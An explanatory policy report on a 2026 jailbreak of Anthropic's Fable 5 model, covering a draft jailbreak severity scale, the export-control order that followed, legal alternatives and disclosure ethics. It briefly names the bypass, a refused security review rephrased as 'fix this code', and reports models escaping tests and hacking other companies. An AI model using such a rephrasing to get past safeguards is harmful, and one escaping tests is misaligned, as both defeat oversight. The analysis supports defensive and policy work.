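| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on only one vulnerability, which scores zero | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
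| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain is about hacking, so a jailbreak scores high if the answers it produces would save an experienced hacker a lot of time. The score falls if most of the answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones, because the attacker still supplies the expertise. Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. A technique that takes a very patient prompter weeks to use, but then produces something no hacker could have written, would score low on ease of weaponization and high on capability gain.

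Assessors add the four scores, and the total determines the provisional level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the provisional level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they may never lower it.

Anthropic gives several reasons to raise a level. A jailbreak might produce one exceptionally dangerous answer, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It might exploit something so basic to the model that fixing it will take a long time, or become worse when combined with another unsolved problem. The floor stops a developer from arguing its own score down, but the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes at the start.

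Anthropic promises to start temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep records. Attackers could use the flaw to steal data, install ransomware or do almost anything else on an affected machine. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in November 2021. Log4Shell received the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard system for rating software flaws.

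If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool could have, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have had a way into a large part of the internet that nobody else had. If the jailbreak found only this one flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which could pull the total down. An assessor could then use the rule for exceptionally dangerous answers to raise the severity level.

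Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and it finds the same flaw in the same code. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model's answer could be identical to the one in 2021, but the level fell because the tools available to everyone else improved.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the same difficulty in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). An ability that counts as advanced today may later become common defensive practice, so a fixed limit on what a model may do soon goes out of date.

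### Scoring Amazon's finding

The ratings below are an unofficial reading of the draft scale, and neither Anthropic nor the government issued them. They assume each side's factual claims are true.

| Axis | If Anthropic's claims are true | If the administration's claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker public models did the same | Above zero, and high if Fable 5 gave help that other models couldn't |
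| Breadth | Not scored | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Uncertain: the bypass was simple, but some of the work was manual |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low while the report was secret, much higher once the press described it |
| Result | CJS-0 | More than informational, but the level depends on evidence that isn't public |

Almost the whole disagreement is about capability gain. Anthropic also told officials that the bypass was relatively simple, apparently to reassure them. But on Anthropic's own scale, simplicity makes a jailbreak more serious, because more people can find and use it. Simplicity therefore weakens Anthropic's case unless the capability gain is zero, in which case it doesn't count.

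The single exploit demonstration is the part most likely to change the result. If Fable 5 found the flaw and wrote the demonstration unaided, while a weaker model could write it only after someone pointed out the flaw, then Fable 5 would have saved the attacker some work and the capability gain would be above zero. Anthropic could probably settle this by publishing the instructions it gave each model, but that would also publish the jailbreak.

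### Criticisms of the scale

If a jailbreak is scored against the tools attackers already have, each powerful model released with weak safeguards lowers the next jailbreak's score by improving those tools. If five developers released equally dangerous models, each could truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing. Anthropic can answer that shutting down one of the five protects nobody, which is largely what happened in June. That is a good argument against acting on Fable 5 alone, but it doesn't show that the five models together are safe.

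An earlier score, set out in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on many models, because one technique then threatens many products. The CJS scale instead rates a jailbreak as less severe if other models give the same answer. The two can be consistent, since 0DIN measures how far a technique spreads and Anthropic measures what an attacker gains from it. But a journalist who saw the two scores side by side could easily think one of them was wrong.

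CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale. Three largely overlap with Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can get or reproduce it. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak lasts for one answer, a long conversation, or an extended task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic has no separate axis for this, although a jailbreak that survives hours of autonomous work could do far more damage than one that yields a single answer. An assessor could count some of the difference under capability gain or ease of weaponization.

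Resilient Cyber compares the proposal with the history of CVSS, which Anthropic cites as a model. CVSS gave security teams a common language, but they came to rely on it too heavily. Its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. It cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and moved to a method that considers the circumstances.

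He expects the same trouble with jailbreaks. One that works on a shop's customer service chatbot might also work on a model that can change a company's live systems, where the same technique would be far more dangerous. The discretion to raise a level helps only if the assessor knows where customers use the model, and the developer of a hosted model often doesn't. A bank would have to adjust the score for its own systems, and he notes that most organisations never did this with CVSS.

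He also objects to developers maintaining the scale that others will use to judge their models. He would prefer that an independent body take over the work, such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and he acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft and the NSA are also founding members.

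Anthropic concedes that any way of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, calls its scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. Herzog welcomed the scale on Amazon's behalf as a "first structure" for judging how severe a problem is and how to respond. Amazon is helping to write the scale, and its own report from June would score zero on it if Anthropic's test results are right.

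## The legal powers behind the order, and the alternatives

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 18 days, only a week after a customer sued over them, so a court had little time to decide whether they were lawful. Congress and the Commerce Department wrote export law mainly for things that people ship or hand over, such as chips, machine tools and blueprints, but someone who uses Claude through Bedrock receives only text.

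### How one company can suddenly need a licence

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department controls exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a licence to export a product on BIS's Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries and covers software and technical data as well as goods. It may also need one for an unlisted product headed for a dangerous use, such as a foreign missile programme. Lawyers call these end-use rules catch-all controls. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, had argued that these controls could already cover a language model that helped another country develop weapons.

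An exporter can't always tell what a customer will do with a product, so BIS can notify the company in an "is informed" letter that certain exports now need a licence because of the risk. The requirement starts at once, and BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts that in August 2022 BIS used such a letter to require the chip company Nvidia to get a licence for selling certain chips to China and Russia. The letters are private, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they often come before public rules on the same subject.

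The deemed-export rule treats the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Much of the argument about Fable 5 is over what counts as a release. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, lawful residents aren't foreign persons under the definition that applied to the order. The order therefore probably didn't cover the Canadian green-card holders in Chris McGuire's complaint, though they lost access along with everyone else.

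Bloomberg published Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter on June 16. He relied on two provisions, and neither fits easily:

- BIS may require a licence when an item could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied this to every foreign person in the world, including citizens of close allies.
- The 2018 Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and even mentions doing so by informing a company. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later testified that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls on Fable 5.

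### What leaves the data centre

If a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer from a data centre in Virginia, three things could count as the export.

| Possible export | Does it reach the programmer? | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | Well, but they haven't gone anywhere |
| Use of the running model | Yes | Poorly, given what BIS has said about remote software |
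| The model's answer | Yes | Depends on the answer |

BIS addressed the middle row in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

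In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have that power yet. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of this, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power an agency may already have, and only one chamber had passed this one.

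The answer would be different if the weights had left the country, and they may have. Fable 5 was available on Bedrock in Virginia and Stockholm on its release day. If AWS was running the model in Stockholm, someone had sent a copy of the weights to Sweden, which is an export in the ordinary sense. Nobody needed a licence for that on June 9, but sending an updated copy on June 13 would have required one. The department therefore probably has more authority over where a cloud provider stores a model than over who uses it.

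### The government's best case

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes model weights as the clearest example of controlled technology, so the government could start with them. BIS could use the weights to justify restrictions on copies abroad and on Anthropic's foreign staff who work with them directly. But most users never have access to the weights, so the government needs another argument to cover those users.

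Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the model's answers might be exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation might be an export. A separate article in Just Security also says that export law can cover what a model writes.

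BIS can't know in advance which prompt will produce that explanation. Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to block it, but Amazon had found a way past them. The government could therefore argue that it had to stop all foreign access until the classifiers worked. This argument fails if the jailbreak produced only harmless answers.

The government could also point to distillation, since a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers alone. Anthropic itself has warned about Chinese developers doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner ordinary finished software as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like its source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving a foreigner access to a model a deemed export.

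Courts might still side with the department. Cremean (2026), in a law review article from before the dispute, argues that courts generally uphold agencies' export decisions. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic was still in force in June, although lawyers had predicted in March that it would quickly fail in court.

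Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on June 15, the day before the letter became public. The letter's text makes the government's case harder, because Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and didn't name any dangerous kind of answer, any controlled hacking tool the models could help build, or any foreign intelligence service that might use them.

### Bullock's objections and the First Amendment

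Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". He argued that the powers Lutnick cited were never meant for a publicly available AI system, especially one that people use only through an API. His argument is mainly about what Congress authorised, and the BIS opinions and the unfinished bill both support it.

He also doubted whether the order was compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government forbids speech or publication in advance. In the 1990s, the government used export controls to stop people publishing encryption software, and courts struck down those rules because source code can express ideas. EFF, which challenged the encryption rules, argues that restricting AI models raises the same concerns.

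The comparison is weaker for Fable 5's weights than for encryption code. LawAI's 2024 memo on existing powers, which Bullock co-wrote, says that model weights may be easier to restrict because they control what a computer does and people can't read them. It also notes that the government can usually control private commercial software with little First Amendment risk. Anthropic has never published Fable 5's weights.

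A model's answers look much more like speech than its weights do, since they are text that someone has asked to read. The government therefore has a stronger First Amendment defense if it says it is controlling the weights, but then it can't reach ordinary users. To reach them, it has to say it is controlling the answers, and defend an order that blocked billions of harmless sentences along with any dangerous ones.

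Lutnick could have used other laws, but none fits neatly. The President's emergency economic powers cover some cloud services, and the Treasury already uses them in sanctions against Russia. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from those powers, so Anthropic or a customer could argue that Claude's answers are exempt.

### What the order meant for the clouds

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, but AWS and Google each ran a copy of Fable 5 for their own customers. Export rules also forbid helping someone else break them, so a cloud provider that knew about the order and kept serving foreign users would have taken a serious risk. AWS could remove the model from Bedrock's catalogue fairly easily, but finding everything that called the model indirectly was harder.

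Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for uses of the suspended models they might have overlooked, check whether any supplier was still sending requests to them, and record when they had cut off access. For example, a sales program might use Fable 5 to draft emails without its users knowing, an automated agent might switch to the newest Claude model by itself, or a smaller company might buy access on Bedrock and resell it inside its own product. The firm thought a company might be responsible even if its software sent a foreign employee's request to the model automatically.

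Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the order, a company could also need a licence for foreign employees who maintain AI systems, whether they work in the United States or abroad. AWS, for example, could need one for an Indian engineer in Seattle who keeps Bedrock running. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with models that can give dangerous help with hacking. Lutnick withdrew the order, which left cloud providers without an official answer.

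### Evidence, notice, review and an end date

Anthropic says it received only a verbal description of the jailbreak. The public received even less information. Just Security suggested that the department could publish the nature of the threat, what a developer had to do about it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. The department could have done this without publishing the jailbreak.

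Anthropic also got little notice, 90 minutes by its own account and a few hours more by the officials'. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said Anthropic's response to the warning had damaged the government's trust. That may explain why officials stopped negotiating with Anthropic, but customers had done nothing to lose the government's trust and got no warning. According to Cato Institute (2026), some legal scholars had discussed using export controls this way, but hardly anyone in the industry was planning for it.

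The department did not need outside approval to issue the order. A court could review it afterwards, but Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A challenger therefore usually has to show that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it weighed the evidence badly.

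Legion LegalTech, an American maker of legal software, sued on June 23 to undo the order. It had built Fable 5 into its products and employed programmers in Canada. Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no entry on the control list covered access to a model in the cloud. The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion what it wanted and probably left the judge little to decide.

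Lutnick didn't publish an end date or a test that Anthropic had to pass. When he let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Another developer couldn't tell from this what it would have to build to avoid the same treatment.

### Acting before the facts are clear

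Still, there is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of technology they are meant for. Officials can restore access to a model, but they can't take back an attack plan once somebody has it. If they had waited for a full technical review and the jailbreak had been as bad as they feared, few people would have defended the delay.

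The argument depends on three quantities:

benefit of a shutdown = chance of serious misuse × cost of that misuse × share of it that the shutdown prevents

Suppose officials saw a 1% chance of an attack that would cost 1,000 times as much as the shutdown. If the shutdown were certain to prevent the attack, its expected benefit would be ten times its cost. But if attackers could get nearly the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, the shutdown might prevent only 5% of the harm, and its expected benefit would be half its cost. On June 12, the government didn't know how much of the harm a shutdown would prevent, and Anthropic's word was not enough to establish it.

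This is a good case for a pause of a few days to let specialists run the same tests on other models, but not for an order with no end date. The case gets weaker with each day the government has to check the facts. It also doesn't explain why officials left comparable models alone if they thought the danger was that urgent.

Critics thought the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed another order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the treatment of Fable 5 "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed", with even less process than the voluntary system. Strictly speaking, this is an overstatement, because Anthropic released Fable 5 without a licence and other developers didn't need one either. But after June, any developer had to consider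 that the government might remove a model it disliked. OpenAI restricted its next model two weeks later at officials' request.

HSF Kramer, an international law firm, asks in *License to Model* (2026) how voluntary government review can be under these conditions. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave critics more reason for concern when he argued that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026) and said that Anthropic wouldn't be returning to the Pentagon. If officials use the threat of export controls to settle other disagreements with a developer, they will be harder to believe when they say a model is dangerous.

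Anthropic doesn't object in principle to government power over releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June, days before the order, that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein, who quotes this, adds that Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### The alternatives

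Several other measures could handle a case like Fable 5, but most either can't stop a model or wouldn't have worked in June.

| Measure | Status | Could it take a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2 executive order | In force, but the testing framework is unpublished | No |
| Anthropic's promises on testing | Made on June 30, 2026 | Only if Anthropic agrees |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | Yes, in the EU |
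| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026 | It would let BIS require licences for remote access |
| A published export rule for models above a technical threshold | Suggested by Mayer Brown | Yes, abroad and for foreign users |

#### The June 2 executive order

Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The agencies had 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the scheme.

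The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, with the NSA and other agencies. According to Pillsbury, the clearinghouse is meant to stop companies duplicating each other's searches for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. The Treasury's role may help explain why officials sent Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

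But the clearinghouse wasn't due until early July, and it wouldn't have been a perfect fit for Amazon's report because it handles flaws in programs such as web browsers and operating systems. The report's important discovery was a way past a model's safeguards, and the researchers already knew about or had planted most of the program flaws. Different people would have to confirm a jailbreak, and a different company would have to fix it.

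In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary testing but didn't publish it (Center for American Progress). Participating developers may know its terms, but their customers and competitors can't check whether the government treats every company alike.

#### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's promises at the end of June go further than the executive order in some ways, but giving the government more early access might not have prevented the June dispute on its own. The government had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its release without finding the problem that Amazon found within about two days. The promise to report significant jailbreaks is more useful, because officials would hear about a problem from the company that can fix it, along with the company's explanation of how serious it is. They would still need their own specialists to check that explanation,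 since Anthropic has a reason to understate the problem.

A promise is also easier to change than a law. Anthropic could stop cooperating, and the government could send another letter even if Anthropic kept every promise. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) makes much the same point in its title.

#### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets out more of the process in public. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it against attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

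Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic's revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year in the autumn, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

Before the Commission can make a developer reduce a systemic risk, it has to evaluate the model and find a serious, well-supported concern. It can also discuss the problem with the developer and accept commitments before ordering anything. The Act handles evidence and review much better than the June order, but it is designed for inspections that take weeks or months. If someone published a dangerous jailbreak, the Commission would probably have to rely on the developer to act first.

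#### Proposals in the United States

The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the weakest part of the government's legal case by giving BIS clear power over remote access. But it wouldn't necessarily give the next developer more notice or better evidence. If it passes without those protections, a sudden shutdown could become easier to defend in court without becoming any fairer.

Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which abilities it is worried about, it could publish a technical threshold in a temporary category of the control list. Every developer could then see the rule and test its models against it. It would be hard to choose a threshold that stays sensible for more than a few months, because other companies' models are improving so quickly.

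Congress was also considering broader legislation. According to Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would create the first federal framework for AI and, for three years, block state laws on developing models. In July the Cato Institute argued that if the government is going to vet models at all, Congress should set the process, and officials should publish their reasons and give companies a chance to respond.

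### Europe's dependence on American decisions

European customers lost Fable 5 because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. A bank in Frankfurt would have lost access even if it had kept every prompt inside the EU, met every European privacy rule and used the model only to debug its own code. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* observes that the order's real motive, whether security or politics, made no difference to customers outside the United States.

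European leaders were worried about depending on American technology well before June. In November 2025, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, met in Berlin for a summit on European digital sovereignty, largely about reducing that dependence. The Fable 5 order came just before the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, where Amodei sat next to Macron and across the table from Trump at a discussion. Amodei reportedly urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over how they regulate AI.

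European governments may find that advice hard to act on. The AI Act gives the Commission new powers to remove an American model from the market, but not to keep one available after Washington has switched it off. To do that, Europe needs a model whose weights are already there and that somebody there has the right to run. A copy of Claude in an AWS data centre in Stockholm doesn't qualify, because Amazon and Anthropic both have to obey American orders.

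A European company can prepare by keeping a second model ready. GPT on the same cloud would protect it against an order aimed only at Anthropic, but not against a wider one. An open-weights model on the company's own machines would be less exposed to US government orders. Some of the best open-weights models, such as Kimi, are Chinese, so an order meant to keep American technology away from China could give European companies a reason to use Chinese models.

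## Disclosure and conflicts of interest when the tester is also investor, host and competitor

Within two days of Fable 5's release, Amazon had told both Anthropic and the US government about a jailbreak it had found. After decades of argument over whom to tell about a flaw and when, security researchers have settled on a process that works fairly well for ordinary software. That process is harder to apply to a jailbreak, and it offers little guidance when the finder owns part of the company that makes the product.

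### How researchers disclose a software flaw

The usual process is coordinated disclosure, which two international standards describe. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company should receive reports of flaws and publish advice about them, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it should investigate and repair them. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who reviewed Amazon's report, helped write both standards.

Suppose a researcher finds that an oddly formed request makes a web server reveal other people's passwords.

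1. She reports it privately to the company that makes the server, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The company confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it.
3. The company writes and tests a fix, and agrees with her on a date for publication.
4. On that date the company releases the fix and a public warning. She can then publish her own account.

Deadlines stop a company from leaving a flaw open for years. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after its first report, whether or not a fix exists, and Google's Project Zero allows 90 days. Anthropic also sets a 90-day limit for flaws its models find in other people's software, but was struggling to meet it in June. The security firm VulnCheck counted a backlog of 23,019 findings, according to Resilient Cyber. Only 1,596 had reached the software's maintainers, and ten were already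 past the limit.

A fix also gives attackers information about the flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, the first within an hour.

Researchers generally accept four reasons for telling a government before a fix exists:

- Attackers are already using the flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, with reporting duties due to start in September 2026, gives manufacturers 24 hours to warn the authorities about this.
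- The company doesn't answer, or refuses to act.
- Many companies' products share the flaw, so somebody has to coordinate the fixes. Otherwise the first company to publish exposes the rest.
- The flaw threatens something like a power grid, and its operators need to take precautions straight away.

In the United States, the finder would normally go to a technical body, such as the CERT Coordination Center or the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Their job is to check the report and pass it on, but neither can take a product off the market.

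Telling a government about a flaw has its own risks, because governments also use flaws to hack. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and many Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence services see the reports. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use, although its official view, as quoted by Anthropic, is that disclosure serves the national interest "in the vast majority of cases."

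### Why a jailbreak is different

According to Luta Security, Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code".

A programmer can repair the web server by correcting a few lines, without honest users noticing. Fable 5 has no equivalent lines to correct, because a model has to recognise what is wrong with insecure code to repair it. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique, but this also means blocking some debugging, which is literally a request to fix code, as Mowshowitz points out in *Fable #6*, a newsletter on the episode.

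The new classifier also lets a small share of attempts through, so a patient attacker can keep trying, although the answers may be of little use.

With hosted models, unlike ordinary software, customers don't have to install fixes, so a developer can protect all of them as soon as it and its cloud partners update the safeguards. The developer can also start with a crude safeguard. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic sent certain risky prompts to a weaker model as a stopgap before the new classifier was ready.

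An attack prompt in plain English may work on a dozen companies' models, so a finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Open-weights models make this worse, since nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded.

Confirming a jailbreak requires establishing what the model produced and then judging whether it is dangerous, and only the first step is technical. Two engineers who test a web server that exposes passwords will both see the passwords and agree that this is bad. Anthropic and the government apparently agreed on what Fable 5 had produced but disagreed completely about whether it was dangerous.

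### How Amazon's conduct compares

Amazon at first followed the usual practice: it promptly notified Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, and it didn't publish its prompts. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11, at most two days after Amazon's researchers found the bypass. By that point, a vendor told of a software flaw might have done little more than acknowledge the report. No public account establishes whether Anthropic had reproduced the result, or whether Amazon had warned Anthropic that it would go to the government.

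Amazon's best justification for disclosing early is that other developers had the same problem. Jassy reportedly stressed to Bessent that he was worried about every lab's frontier models, which is a good reason to bring in a coordinator who can contact all of them. The other accepted reasons are weaker. There is no solid public evidence that attackers were using the technique. Anthropic was responding to officials, even if they disliked its answers. The danger to banks or power grids would have been a good reason if the finding was as serious as officials believed, but two people familiar with the report's contents thought it wasn't.

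The choice of Bessent is harder to defend than the timing. He could get the whole administration's attention, but he runs the Treasury and had no obvious way to test the claim himself. The government's AI testers at CAISI could have tested it, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked them to reproduce the bypass before the order went out. In Jassy's defense, White House officials reportedly sent him to Bessent.

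Moussouris made the technique public within days. She quoted both prompts on her company's website because she considered them ordinary defensive requests. Fable 5 was offline by then, but the other models were still online. If officials were right about the danger, her post did more to spread the technique than anything Amazon is known to have done.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations between Anthropic and the government. But Amazon's researchers kept helping with the technical work, and Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with them. People who find software flaws often help in this way because they know best whether a fix works.

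### Amazon's reasons to report, keep quiet or exaggerate

Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* offered three explanations: "Petty, vindictive, or pragmatic?" Resilient Cyber called the conflict of interest "hard to overstate". Amazon's interests conflict with Anthropic's and with one another, and several of them gave Amazon reason to stay silent.

| Amazon's role | Reason to report | Reason to stay silent | Reason to exaggerate |
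|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | A later disaster could cost it far more | A scandal lowers the value of its stake before a listing | Almost none |
| Host | Attackers might use its machines | It would anger one of its largest tenants | None |
| Reseller | Its customers expect safe products | It could lose a new product | Very little |
| Anthropic's customer | Amazon's own products rely on Claude | Stricter safeguards would interrupt its engineers' work | None |
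| Rival developer | Trouble for a better model helps Nova | Officials might restrict Nova next | Yes, to slow a competitor |
| Government contractor | Agencies expect to hear about threats | Little | Yes, to look vigilant |

As an investor, Amazon had more to lose than to gain from a scandal. A 10% fall in value would have cost it more than $7 billion on its existing holding, even at the spring valuation. Amazon also planned to invest up to $20 billion more, and the same fall would have saved it about $2 billion on those purchases if the price of the new shares followed the market.

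The shutdown probably made little difference to Amazon as a host, because customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Claude Opus 4.8, often on the same Amazon chips. As a reseller, Amazon lost its newest offering after three days, and some of its engineers complained to colleagues that they had never got to try the model.

Online critics suspected that the episode was meant to strengthen AWS as the place to buy Claude, according to Resilient Cyber. Their reasoning is hard to follow, since the order removed Fable 5 from AWS's Bedrock as well as everywhere else.

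Amazon's competing models give it the most plausible commercial motive, because a crackdown on the strongest models would have given Nova time to catch up. But a customer who lost Fable 5 was much more likely to choose Opus or GPT than Nova. The trouble also spread to OpenAI, in which Amazon had also agreed to invest. Amazon would have had to hurt two large investments to help a product that few of those customers wanted.

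Critics have paid less attention to Amazon's government business. In 2022 the Pentagon picked Amazon as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, and AWS also runs data centres for classified work. If Amazon had known about a weakness in Fable 5 and said nothing, an attack exploiting it at a federal agency would have been extremely awkward for the company. Many officials were already angry with Anthropic, so a warning about its model was unlikely to annoy them. That may have made the warning easier to give without being the reason for it.

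Jassy's warning apparently influenced officials more than anyone else's, but his motive is unknown. An internal message about helping Nova, or a bad Nova result that Amazon left out of its warning, might prove a commercial motive, but neither has come to light. Amazon told Anthropic promptly and brought up every lab's models, which suggests sincere concern, though the account of what Jassy said comes partly from people close to Amazon.

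Sincere people can still be biased in what they look for. All the models that Amazon's researchers are known to have tested were Anthropic's. The researchers may have had an innocent reason, such as the launch of a new Claude model that week, but the evidence that reached officials covered only one developer, regardless of what Jassy said about others.

### The case for going to the government

If a developer's safeguards fail, others suffer too. AWS's customers include banks, hospitals and public agencies, and an attacker could have used Fable 5 against any of them, through Claude.ai as easily as through Bedrock. Anthropic could repair the safeguards, but it couldn't warn the whole electricity industry or tell federal agencies to prepare.

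Anthropic also had a strong incentive to play down a problem with its main new product while it was preparing to sell shares. Developers can also miss problems in their own models. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that their models had escaped tests and hacked other companies, sometimes without anyone noticing for months, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*. If developers alone decide what to tell officials, officials will sometimes learn about problems late.

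Few outsiders can do what a large cloud provider did here. It has specialists who can find a jailbreak and can reach a cabinet member by phone, and the developer can't easily retaliate against it. An investor's warning is also more believable in one respect, because the investor stands to lose money if officials take it seriously.

### The case against

Amazon decided which models to test, what to report and whom to tell. Suppose five developers' models are equally weak, and a provider tests one of them thoroughly and the other four hardly at all. Even if the provider reports its findings honestly, officials will conclude that the first developer is careless, when its model may simply have been tested more thoroughly.

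Developers may also share less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's report that the order could make AI labs less open with the government. Anthropic had told officials several times that Fable 5 was coming on June 9, according to a source close to the company quoted by Axios, but this didn't protect it. A developer deciding whether to share an ambiguous finding, or to give a host's testers an early version, now has to consider that a finding could lead to a shutdown.

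The public record so far is mixed. Anthropic promised the government more access at the end of June and kept working with Amazon on a severity scale. But a company under threat will naturally promise openness, and it may still become more guarded in the casual conversations between engineers where doubtful findings first come up, which outsiders cannot measure.

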